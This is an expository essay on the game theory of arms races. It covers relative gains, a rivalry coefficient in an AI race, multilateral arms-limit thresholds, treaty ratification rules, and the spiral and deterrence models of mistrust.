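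Neither state will want an agreement unless R is higher than P. One way to raise R is to link arms limits to another issue, such as trade. If a limit on arms came with benefits worth 1.5, R would rise to 3.5 and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Benefits worth 2.5 would raise R to 4.5 and make it a stag hunt. But someone has to provide those benefits. If only one state has deadlock preferences, its rival may be willing to provide them in exchange for a limit, but if both have deadlock preferences, neither has a reason to.

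The other way is for P to fall, for example because the race becomes more expensive or more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Players choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development adds to a player's own risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 each, while two who always choose unsafe development can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore worth more once the risk exceeds about 13%. Unsafe development still gives a higher payoff in every round, so the players then want a limit but are tempted to break it.

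## What happens when states care about being ahead?

The payoffs so far have counted only what each state gets for itself, which political scientists call its absolute gains. A state may also care about its relative gains, or how much more or less it gets than its rival, because a rival that gains more from a deal today may be the stronger side in a later dispute. Enough concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and, when one state has a lead, a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock.

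### Grieco's claim

In the early 1980s Axelrod, Keohane and others argued that self-interested states could cooperate under anarchy, helped by repeated dealings and international institutions. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. A state has nobody to protect it, so its security depends on how strong it is compared with others. It will therefore refuse or leave an arrangement that gives its partners more than it gets, even if it would gain a great deal itself.

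A government that cared only about being ahead would have no reason to play tit for tat, because that strategy never finishes a match ahead of its opponent.

Grieco also put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes and criticises. A state's utility is its own payoff minus *k* times the gap between its rival's payoff and its own, where *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. Dividing everything by 1 + *k* leaves the state's preferences unchanged and gives a simpler version:

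utility = own payoff − *r* × rival's payoff, where *r* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 0, *r* is also 0, and the state cares only about its own payoff. If *k* is 1, *r* is 1/2. *r* stays below 1 however large *k* becomes.

Lieshout objects that the formula permits deals that Grieco's verbal claim rules out. If a state expects 25 from an arrangement that gives its partner 60, and *k* is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Because this is above zero, the state should accept, although its partner gains more than twice as much. This seems more like a strength of the formula than a flaw, since governments do sometimes accept the smaller share of a good deal, and the formula allows for this while still making a large gap a reason to refuse.

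His more serious objection is that Grieco does not compare the deal with what would happen without it. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more, because the alternative is worse. In an arms race, the alternative to a limit is usually more racing, so the relevant comparison is between the gap under the limit and the gap that more racing would produce.

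### From a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma

In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, each state gets 4 when both restrain, so the adjusted value is 4 − 4*r*. A state that arms alone gets 3 while its rival gets 1, so its adjusted value is 3 − *r*. The adjusted value is 2 − 2*r* for mutual arming and 1 − 3*r* for restraining alone.

| *r* | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
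| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | −1.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A state prefers arming alone to mutual restraint when 3 − *r* > 4 − 4*r*, or *r* > 1/3. At *r* = 1/3, the state dislikes each unit its rival gains one third as much as it values a unit of its own. Arming alone still gives it less than mutual restraint would, but leaves its rival worse off by enough to make up for the loss.

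Mutual restraint becomes harder to achieve even before *r* reaches 1/3. To choose restraint, a state needs to be 50% sure that its rival will do the same when *r* = 0, and 75% sure when *r* = 0.2. The threshold rises because mutual restraint has lost most of its advantage over arming alone, and being the only one unarmed has become worse.

In general, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *r* exceeds (R − T)/(R − S). If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4, this threshold rises from 1/3 to 7/9. Two states with much to gain from mutual restraint can therefore care a good deal about being ahead and still be in a stag hunt.

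Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states and give scholars a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he argues that they matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Simple calculations partly support his argument. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, any concern for relative gains makes restraint harder to sustain. The discount factor a state needs under grim trigger rises from 0.5 at *r* = 0 to 0.8 at *r* = 0.5. In the stag hunt, restraint remains an equilibrium without any threat of punishment until *r* passes 1/3. But the trust needed for restraint rises with *r*, so a modest concern for relative gains can be enough to start a race between two nervous states.

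### A leader with something to lose

Caring about being ahead does not produce deadlock as long as *r* is below 1. When both states restrain (R) or both arm (P), each gets the same payoff as its rival, so the adjustment multiplies R and P by the same factor, 1 − *r*. If R was larger than P before the adjustment, it is still larger afterwards. A state would prefer an equal race to an equal limit only if it minded its rival's gains more than it valued its own.

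Deadlock becomes possible when the outcomes are unequal. Suppose one state has better technology and would stay ahead if both raced, while a treaty would hold both to the same level. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower restrains | Follower arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **Leader arms** | 6, 1 | 4, 2 |

If each state cares only about its own payoff, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer the treaty to the race. If *r* is 0.5 for both, the payoffs become:

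| | Follower restrains | Follower arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | −1, 5 |
| **Leader arms** | 5.5, −2 | 3, 0 |

The follower still has prisoner's dilemma preferences, and the treaty would raise its payoff from 0 to 2.5. But the leader now prefers the race (3) to the treaty (2.5), which makes it a deadlock player. In the original payoffs, the treaty gives the leader 1 more than the race and the follower 3 more, so the leader refuses once *r* exceeds the ratio of those gains, 1/3. Grieco's claim is most convincing here, because the leader turns down a treaty that would make it better off on the grounds that it would help its rival more.

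Different terms could persuade the leader to accept a treaty. The two states get a total of 6 from the race and 10 from the treaty, so the treaty gives them 4 more units to share. If it let the leader keep some of its lead, with 6 for the leader and 4 for the follower, each would get 2 more than in the race. At *r* = 0.5 the leader's payoff would be 4 instead of 3, and the follower's 1 instead of 0. Both would want this treaty, though each would still be tempted to break it. A leader's refusal of equal limits is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse every limit.

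This remedy works only if restraint creates something to share. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues, following Wagner, that the things states might fight over are usually fixed in amount, so a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India confirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it held, and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

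The argument is right for a border, and the formula gives the same result. If two payoffs always add up to the same total, a state that maximises its own payoff is already minimising its rival's, so changing *r* doesn't change what it does. An arms limit is different because it can save both sides money and reduce the risk of war. The post calls these benefits dividends rather than absolute gains, but they still give two rivals a reason to sign.

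### More than two states

With only two states, A falls behind whenever B gets ahead. Snidal's main result is that this effect weakens as the number of states grows.

Suppose a deal gives A 3 and B 5. If B is A's only rival, A's utility from the deal is 3 − 5*r*, so A refuses if *r* is above 0.6. Now suppose there is a third state, C, which gets nothing from the deal, and A compares itself with the average of its rivals. That average is 2.5, so A's utility is 3 − 2.5*r*, which is positive even if *r* is 1. A falls behind B but moves ahead of C. A may also lose out by refusing, because B can make the deal with C instead. E-IR, a website on international relations, makes a similar point about trade, where a state that holds out over relative gains will often find others willing to take its place.

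In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument. Snidal answers with a further proof that his result does not depend on the assumptions Grieco objects to. A research proposal listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects, argues that Snidal considers only two states cooperating while others stay outside, and that his conclusions are wrong for public goods, which benefit many states at once.

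The example also depends on A caring about B and C equally. If A gives B nine times as much weight as C, its utility is 3 − 4.5*r*, and it refuses once *r* is above 2/3, barely higher than the threshold when B was its only rival. Snidal acknowledges that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. His result is therefore reassuring about trade among dozens of countries, but much less so about two great powers that compare themselves mainly with each other.

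### Why a gap might matter

The formula takes *r* as given. In the model Powell (1991) presents in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, a state's concern with being ahead depends on the constraints it faces, above all whether its rival could profitably use force against it.

Suppose that A cares only about its own payoff, and that a deal would again give A 3 and B 5. B's extra strength would then allow it to win a war and take 6 from A. If B would lose 8 in the fighting, it will not attack, so A can sign and keep its 3. If B would lose only 4, it will attack and leave A with 3 − 6 = −3, before counting A's own losses in the war, so A refuses the deal. An observer might conclude that A cares about relative gains in the second case but not in the first, although A's preferences are the same in both.

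The blog post compares this with how economists explain firms' behaviour. They assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both maximise profit, and explain their different behaviour by differences in the market. By the same reasoning, an analyst who builds a fear of falling behind into a state's preferences has assumed something that needed explaining. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco replies that Powell's model is constructive but leaves out other important reasons why states are sensitive to gaps. Prestige might be one, since a government can want to be first without expecting a war.

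Fearon's work supports Powell's approach for arms races. In his 2011 model, an attacker needs *m* times the defender's arms to conquer it. A rival with 50% more arms is no threat if *m* is 3 but can conquer if *m* is 1.2. How much a state should fear a gap therefore depends on military technology.

His 2018 article reconsiders the debate over cooperation under anarchy with a similar model, in which arms can deter or conquer but also help a state get its way in disputes that never come to war. Two rivals can agree to hold fewer arms than they would in open competition, but if they cut too far, one could gain by suddenly building up and attacking. So two states that do not care about being ahead may still have to maintain expensive forces indefinitely, and the main harm from anarchy may be the expense of those forces rather than failure to cooperate on trade or other issues. That seems a better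 account of most arms races than jealousy, although it does not explain why a government would keep building long after it is safe.

### The rivalry coefficient in an AI race

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use the same kind of utility to argue that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do.) Each country's security is *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ, where *m*ᵢ is its own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than 0. This is the relative-gains formula with ψ in place of *r*, except that ψ may be above 1.

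Catalini and colleagues assume that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability. A country that pauses to work on safety then loses ground if its rival keeps going, so both cut safety work to the minimum. They justify the assumption about security by arguing that the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. They apply the same reasoning to competing AI laboratories.

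The conclusion that both countries race follows almost directly from the absence of a safety term in the utility function. Racing raises a country's *m*ᵢ without lowering its utility in any other way, so it would be the best choice even if ψ were 0 and the country did not care about its rival at all.

The rivalry coefficient affects whether the two countries would prefer a mutual pause. Suppose a country's capability is 1 if it pauses and 2 if it races.

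| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General value | 2 − ψ | 1 − ψ | 2 − 2ψ | 1 − 2ψ | |
| ψ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Deadlock |
| ψ = 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If ψ is below 1, each country values its own progress more than it minds its rival's, so both prefer the race and the game is deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, when each country would give up its own progress to stop its rival's. Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be positive, so their utility function does not by itself make the race a prisoner's dilemma. They argue elsewhere in the paper that misaligned AI harms everyone, but the countries' security payoffs do not include that harm.

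Including shared harm from racing can produce the dilemma at a lower ψ. If ψ stays at 0.5 and each country that races adds an expected harm *h* to both, the game is still deadlock when *h* is below 0.25. It is a prisoner's dilemma when *h* is between 0.25 and 1, and harmony when *h* is above 1, because racing then harms a country more than the extra capability benefits it. The size of the shared danger therefore explains much of what the paper attributes to rivalry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also gets its dilemma by adding risk to a deadlock, although each player there faces a separate risk rather than a shared one.

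A lead can also give the two states different preferences. If the leader's capability would be 3 in a race and the follower's 2, with 1 each in a pause, then at ψ = 1 both get 0 from the pause, but the leader gets 1 from the race and the follower gets −1. The leader therefore has deadlock preferences and the follower has prisoner's dilemma preferences, as in the earlier treaty example. To apply this to the United States and China, one would need to know how their political leaders rank a race against a pause, which can't be derived from the formula.

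Powell's question about where the concern comes from also applies to ψ. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much of the case for racing depends on the assumption that whoever alone controls AGI will have a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, the other countries could at least jointly resist domination by the winner, and they might catch up in time. A country that believed this would have less reason to fear its rival's progress, so its ψ would be lower. In the model without shared harm, however, lowering ψ does not stop the race, because each country still wants the technology for itself.

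## How many states must join for restraint to hold?

The United States blamed Russian cheating when it left the INF Treaty in 2019. Zagare (2021) argues in *Multilateral Arms Races* that the withdrawal was aimed mainly at China, which was not a party to the treaty and was building up its missiles while the treaty kept comparable American ones out of Asia. A limit between two states can fail because of a third, so the number of rivals it has to cover matters.

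### The smallest group that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling showed how to extend the two-player games to any number of players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He gives every player the same two choices and the same payoffs, and assumes that only the number making each choice matters. In his many-player prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by arming, however many others restrain, but every state is better off when more of the others restrain. Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members are better off restraining together than in a race among all the states, even if nobody else joins them.

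The table gives one state's payoffs in two games with five states. Arming pays the same in both.

| Other states that restrain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **State restrains, prisoner's dilemma** | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **State restrains, stag hunt** | −5 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

If all five states arm, each gets 0. If only two restrain, they get −1 each, which is worse than if all had armed. If three restrain, they get 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 each in the stag hunt, so *k* is 3 in both games.

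In the prisoner's dilemma, any of the three restrained states could get 4 instead of 1 by arming, and the gain is just as large in a group of four or five. In the stag hunt, a member of a group of three also gains by leaving (4 instead of 3), but an outsider gains by joining (7 instead of 6). Once four states restrain, none gains by leaving and the fifth gains by joining. A stag hunt group therefore needs three members to be better off than in a race, but four to hold together without enforcement.

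Schelling argued that the two games may differ only in the number of players. If the stag hunt had only three states, the last two columns would disappear and arming would be best in every remaining column, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Adding states can therefore make restraint easier, but only if the new states' weapons don't harm the states that restrain themselves. Schelling contrasts whalers who share the cost of a lighthouse with whalers who limit their catch. The lighthouse is worth paying for however many others use it free, but limiting the catch is pointless if enough others hunt without limit. An arms limit is usually closer to the second case, because three states that disarm may be safe among five but not among fifty.

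A group that reaches *k* may also stop growing. With three states restraining in the prisoner's dilemma above, the two outsiders get 6 each. If both joined, they would get 5 each, so they would rather stay out even if they could make a binding agreement with each other.

### Two states out of three

Zagare applies the same idea to a race among three states. Each state that restrains itself creates benefits worth 2, such as a lower risk of war, that all three share equally, but it alone loses 1 by doing so.

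| States that restrain | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A state always gets 1/3 more by arming, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But two states that restrain while the third arms get 1/3 each, compared with 0 in a three-way race.

Whether two states can gain by restraining themselves depends on *r*, the benefit one state's restraint produces divided by its cost. With *n* states in the race, each member of a restraining group of *m* gets *mr*/*n* − 1, so the group gains if *m* > *n*/*r*.

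| Value of *r* with three states | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Deadlock: even restraint by all three is worse than the race |
| 1 to 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma in which only all three together can gain |
| 1.5 to 3 | Prisoner's dilemma in which two can gain without the third |
| Above 3 | Harmony: each restrains whatever the others do |

A pair that gains from restraint is still fragile, since either member could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by arming. Zagare suggests that a shared threat might hold the pair together for a while. One very large state might also receive enough of the benefit to show restraint even if no other state did. Alliances could also make restraint worthwhile. If four states formed two blocs of two that each decided as one, restraint would be the better choice for both blocs whenever *r* was above 2. Schelling found that merging players into two equal blocs can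 leave a prisoner's dilemma in place or turn it into a stag hunt, chicken or harmony.

The pair can also give the third state a share of their gains to join. The three get a total of 2 when two restrain and 3 when all do. If the pair offers the outsider 5/3 instead of the 4/3 it gets by arming, the two original members keep 2/3 each, twice what they get when only they restrain. Zagare takes this argument from the political scientist Norman Schofield and sees something like it in the Washington naval limits of 1922, when the United States and Britain made concessions to Japan. But Schofield assumes that players can transfer payoffs as freely as money, and security is hard to transfer. The arrangement also leaves all three with a reason to cheat.

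Larger groups cooperate less in some experiments but more in others. Zagare cites several in which groups of three cooperated less often than pairs in a prisoner's dilemma, and one from 1976 in which larger groups cooperated more if the gain from full cooperation grew faster than the group. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game and less in a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

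### When restraint needs a minimum number

In Zagare's game, each state that shows restraint adds the same benefit. The games in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) have almost the same payoffs, except that nobody benefits until a minimum number of players contribute.

With three states, *r* = 2 and a minimum of two, if one member of a restraining pair arms, its payoff now falls from 1/3 to 0, because the whole benefit is lost. The pair is therefore stable, although the third state still prefers to stay out, since it gets 4/3 by arming and only 1 by joining. With a minimum of three, a state that arms while the other two restrain reduces its own payoff from 1 to 0. The game is then a stag hunt, because all three restraining is an equilibrium and so is all three arming.

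Pacheco and colleagues mostly examine large populations in which players meet in random groups and copy those who do better. In their model, with groups of three, a minimum of two contributors and *r* = 2.4, contributing dies out if fewer than half the population contribute at the start. If more than half do, the share of contributors settles at five sixths rather than 100%, because a player whose two partners both contribute does better by free riding. Pacheco and colleagues compare this to three people in a boat that needs two rowers.

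Their most discouraging result is for a population that consists of a single group, as the states in one arms race do. Contributors then always lose out, whatever the minimum, because a free rider does better than a contributor by exactly the amount the contributor gives up, and the model's players copy whoever is ahead. A government could still choose restraint if it compared the outcome with what it would get by arming, rather than with its rivals' results. The result is therefore a version of the relative gains problem, and it has little bearing on governments that don't mind some free riding.

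### Five states, each 90% reliable

Suppose five states consider a limit, and each thinks every other state is 90% likely to comply, independently of the rest. Each has the stag hunt payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = −10. R and T now apply if enough of the others comply, and P and S apply if too few do. As before, the trust threshold is 12/13, or 92%.

If the limit works only when all five states comply, a state that complies needs the other four to comply too. The chance of that is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so it should arm. If four are enough, it needs at least three of the other four. The chance that exactly three comply is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or 29%. Adding the 66% chance that all four comply gives 95%, so the state should comply.

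| | All five needed | Four are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that enough others comply | 66% | 95% |
| Above the 92% threshold? | No | Yes |
| Reliability each other state would need | 98% | 88% |

Allowing for one defector makes a very large difference, but only if the states' decisions are independent. If the other four would all comply or all arm together, the chance is 90% under either rule, which is not enough. Arms races probably fall between these two cases, because one state's cheating gives the others a reason to arm.

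The example also assumes that a state prefers to restrain itself even when the limit would work without it. A state tempted to free ride will consider the chance that its own restraint decides whether the limit works. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, shows that such a player contributes only if this chance is at least as large as what it gives up by contributing, divided by the benefit.

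Suppose a state that restrains itself gives up half of what a working limit is worth to it. It will then restrain itself only if its restraint has more than a 50% chance of deciding whether the limit works. If all five states are needed, that chance is 66%, the probability that the other four comply, so the state restrains itself. If four are enough, its restraint is decisive only when exactly three others comply, which has a 29% chance, so it arms. Changing the others' reliability wouldn't help, because the chance that exactly three of them comply never exceeds about 42%. The strict rule therefore suits states that are tempted to exploit others, while the lenient rule suits states that are afraid of being exploited.

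### How treaties set the number

A treaty can set a minimum by stating which states, or how many, must ratify before it binds any of them. Suppose every state must ratify. A state that ratifies while another refuses is then not bound, so it gets P instead of S. With the payoffs above, a stag hunt state's trust threshold for ratifying falls from 92% to zero. A prisoner's dilemma state should ratify too, because staying out would only prolong the race. A deadlock state would refuse, and its refusal alone would stop the treaty. The protection also ends once the treaty is in force, because members can then cheat.

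| Treaty | Who must ratify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force since 1970; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Any 40 states | In force since 1999; the United States, Russia and China never joined |

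The 44 states named in the test ban treaty had nuclear research or power reactors when diplomats negotiated it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of them. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. If each of 44 states independently had a 99% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only 64%.

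*Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an article in The Strategist by a former adviser to New Zealand's government, describes how the rule came about. China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan had to be bound, Russia would not join without China's agreement, and Britain wanted the same formula. India disliked the treaty because it set no timetable for disarmament and permitted some laboratory tests, but it had promised not to obstruct others. The rule meant the treaty could not take effect without India, so India blocked it at the negotiating conference. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). India tested nuclear weapons less than two years later.

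China's demand makes sense for a state that feared giving up tests while its neighbour India continued them. But a state that did not want the treaty at all could make the same demand, expecting it to fail. China's failure to ratify fits either motive.

The large majority at the UN is less surprising than the treaty's failure since. Zagare cites political scientist Russell Hardin's proof that in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would generally win a majority vote against any other outcome. A state can vote for restraint without making the sacrifices that practising it requires.

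Even so, most nuclear states have stopped testing. North Korea is the only one that has tested this century, and its last test was in 2017. This looks like a stag hunt in which each state holds back while the others do, helped by a global network of monitoring stations. It may be closer to harmony for states that can maintain their weapons with computer simulations and tests that produce no nuclear explosion. The restraint is not secure, however. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and the UN's disarmament chief warned that one test could set off others.

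Any forty states could bring the landmine convention into force, so no single state could veto it, but its members had no assurance that their most dangerous neighbours would join. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Stag hunt players would be expected to do the same if they feared being the only side without the weapon.

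The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule for entry into force is a compromise, since it names a few essential states and requires a set number of others. It still could not protect every member from neighbours that stayed out. Pakistan long said that it would join if India did, and neither has joined.

The United States would have accepted a similar rule for the test ban, requiring ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers and a fixed number of other states. Under that rule, India could not have blocked the treaty, but it would still not be in force because China and the United States have never ratified it. India proposed requiring any 65 states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, so under India's rule the ban would now bind most of the world, but not China or the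 United States.

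## Is the rival afraid or ambitious, and how can one tell?

A government that sees its neighbour building tanks has to work out why. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two answers, which political scientists now call the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the spiral model, the neighbour arms because it is afraid of being attacked, so threats make it arm faster. In the deterrence model, it arms out of ambition, so concessions encourage it to ask for more.

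According to teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the two models have the same structure. In both, a state causes a war with a policy it wrongly expects to make its rival comply. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model. Jervis later linked the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, according to adambrown.info, a site of reading notes on political science.

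### Two readings of the same build-up

A fearful state has stag hunt preferences, and an ambitious one has prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences. Most formal work uses a version of this division. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a handbook chapter on such models, gives "normal" states stag hunt preferences and "bad" ones prisoner's dilemma preferences. Of the two ambitious types, only the one with prisoner's dilemma preferences would benefit from a mutual limit.

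A build-up alone can't show whether a state is afraid or ambitious, because both kinds of state buy the same tanks. A frightened state may even buy them without doubting its rival's aims. If everyone knows that A is peaceful but A is unsure about B, A arms in case B is ambitious. A peaceful B foresees this and arms too. Peace in this model requires each state to trust the other, so a state known to be peaceful may still end up in a race.

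Neither side has to be confused for a spiral to occur. A government can know that its defences will alarm its neighbours and build them anyway. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals driven by misperception from those that come from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe.

Some analysts look at who moved first, but the order of events is weak evidence of motive. The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) argues that America was never the main cause of an action-reaction race with Moscow, and that the Soviet Union sometimes built while the United States stood still. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Soviet forces merely responded to American ones. But a fearful state that starts from behind will also keep building while its rival stands still, because it is trying to catch up.

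### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose A is a stag hunt player with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. A chooses first, and B sees the choice before responding. A's payoff depends on what kind of rival B is.

| | B is fearful | B is ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 (B restrains too) | 1 (B arms) |
| **A arms** | 2 (B arms too) | 2 (B arms) |

A loses 2 by arming against a fearful rival and 1 by trusting an ambitious one. If *p* is the probability that B is fearful, restraint is the better policy when 4*p* + (1 − *p*) ≥ 2, so *p* must be at least 1/3. In general, the condition is *p* ≥ (P − S)/(R − S). When both states chose at the same moment, A had to be 50% sure of B's restraint under the same payoffs. A needs less trust here because a fearful B will arm if it sees A arming, so A can no longer get T.

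If S is −10 instead of 1, A must be 86% sure. Two governments with the same opinion of a rival can therefore be right to follow opposite policies, and some quarrels between hawks and doves may come from different views of how bad it would be to be caught unarmed.

A grid like this may understate the danger of threatening a frightened rival. Jervis, writing about the superpowers, worried that leaders in the last stages of a deep conflict might come to see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

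B may also misread what A has done. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is ambitious. Suppose also that an ambitious A always arms and B always notices, while a peaceful A does not arm but B sometimes thinks it has. After a report that A has armed, B can update its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

| Chance that B mistakes restraint for arming | B's belief that A is ambitious, after the report |
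|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

With the payoffs above, a stag hunt player arms once it thinks the other side is more likely than not to have armed. So at a 10% error rate, B arms whenever it gets a report that A has armed, although 47% of these reports are false. Better intelligence makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes B more certain that A has armed when one occurs. Because A has to allow for B arming on a false alarm, the trust it needs to restrain itself rises from 33% to 37%.

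*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* suggests that such errors are more likely between peoples with little shared history and in areas where military activity is hard to observe, such as cyber operations. The chapter offers this as speculation, since much less is known about what causes misperception than about what causes mistrust. There is at least some data on mistrust. In Africa, for example, places that saw conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict after independence and lower levels of trust.

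### Kydd's model of the spiral

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that suspicion can grow even between states that reason perfectly well, though writers on arms races often blame it on psychological bias.

Each state in the model is either a security seeker or greedy, and each privately gathers intelligence about the other, which may be wrong. A state can therefore be unsure both what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it. Each side can build weapons and attack in the first round, but can only attack in the second. Attacking first brings an advantage, since otherwise two security seekers would have no reason to fight. Unlike players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither state cooperates out of fear of later punishment.

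Some invented figures show how the reasoning goes. One state in five is greedy, and intelligence reports are right 80% of the time. Greedy states always build, and security seekers build only if their report says the rival is greedy. A is a security seeker, and these are its estimates of the chance that B is greedy:

| A's own report on B | Before B acts | If B builds | If B does not build |
|---|---|---|---|
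| Peaceful | 6% | 24% | 0% |
| Greedy | 50% | 83% | 0% |

A knows that it is peaceful, so it thinks a peaceful B would probably have received a correct report and had no need to build. That makes building look suspicious. If A knew that B had received a false report, it would expect B to build whether or not B was peaceful, and the build-up would not change its estimate of B. So a build-up should worsen a rational rival's opinion only to the extent that the rival thinks a peaceful state would have felt safe enough not to build.

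A government that asks "they have nothing to fear from us, so why are they arming?" is validly inferring that its rival is ambitious, but from a premise that may be false. Critics who reply that fear explains the build-up need some reason to think the rival really was afraid.

In this model, two trusting security seekers can identify each other because neither builds arms. A fearful one builds them and so looks just like a greedy state. Kydd also examined when even fearful security seekers can hold back, and found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to do so to signal good intentions. Presumably they have less to gain from building and more to gain from reassuring the other side. If that is right, the model gives little reason for optimism about rivalries between strong, rich states, which can afford to build.

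Kydd later argued that "tragic" spirals, in which two states race though both are merely afraid, are probably a small share of actual conflicts, especially as information improves. The invented figures are consistent with this. Both states build in 32% of all pairs, and both are security seekers in only 8% of those cases. If intelligence is right 90% of the time, that share drops to 2%.

But the result depends heavily on how common greedy states are. If only one state in twenty were greedy, and a bad report still frightened the others into building, the share at 80% accuracy would be 32%. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* also disputes Kydd's conclusion for lasting rivalries. When the two sides keep responding to each other, tragic conflict can be quite likely even if misperception is extremely rare.

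Rivals who meet repeatedly also face the problem of not knowing what the other side has seen, which the chapter calls misunderstanding. If B arms after a false alarm, A may not know there was an alarm. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a remedy in which one side makes a sacrifice to reassure the other only after it has seen something alarming.

### Two peaceful states that know it

Correctly judging a rival's motive may not stop an arms race. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for both states if it favours the attacker, and a stag hunt for both if it favours the defender. Each state measures the balance for itself, with a tiny error.

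Suppose each state restrains only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. A state that measures a clear advantage for the attacker arms. If states restrain at all, there is some lowest measurement of the defender's advantage at which they do so. But a state with exactly that measurement thinks there is an even chance that its rival's is lower, in which case the rival arms. Those odds are too low for it to restrain, so it arms too. The same argument rules out every other candidate for the lowest measurement, so no state ever restrains, however strongly the technology favours defence.

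Both states may be certain that the game is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain. They may still arm if each is unsure what the other thinks it believes. In many versions of the model, talking beforehand doesn't help.

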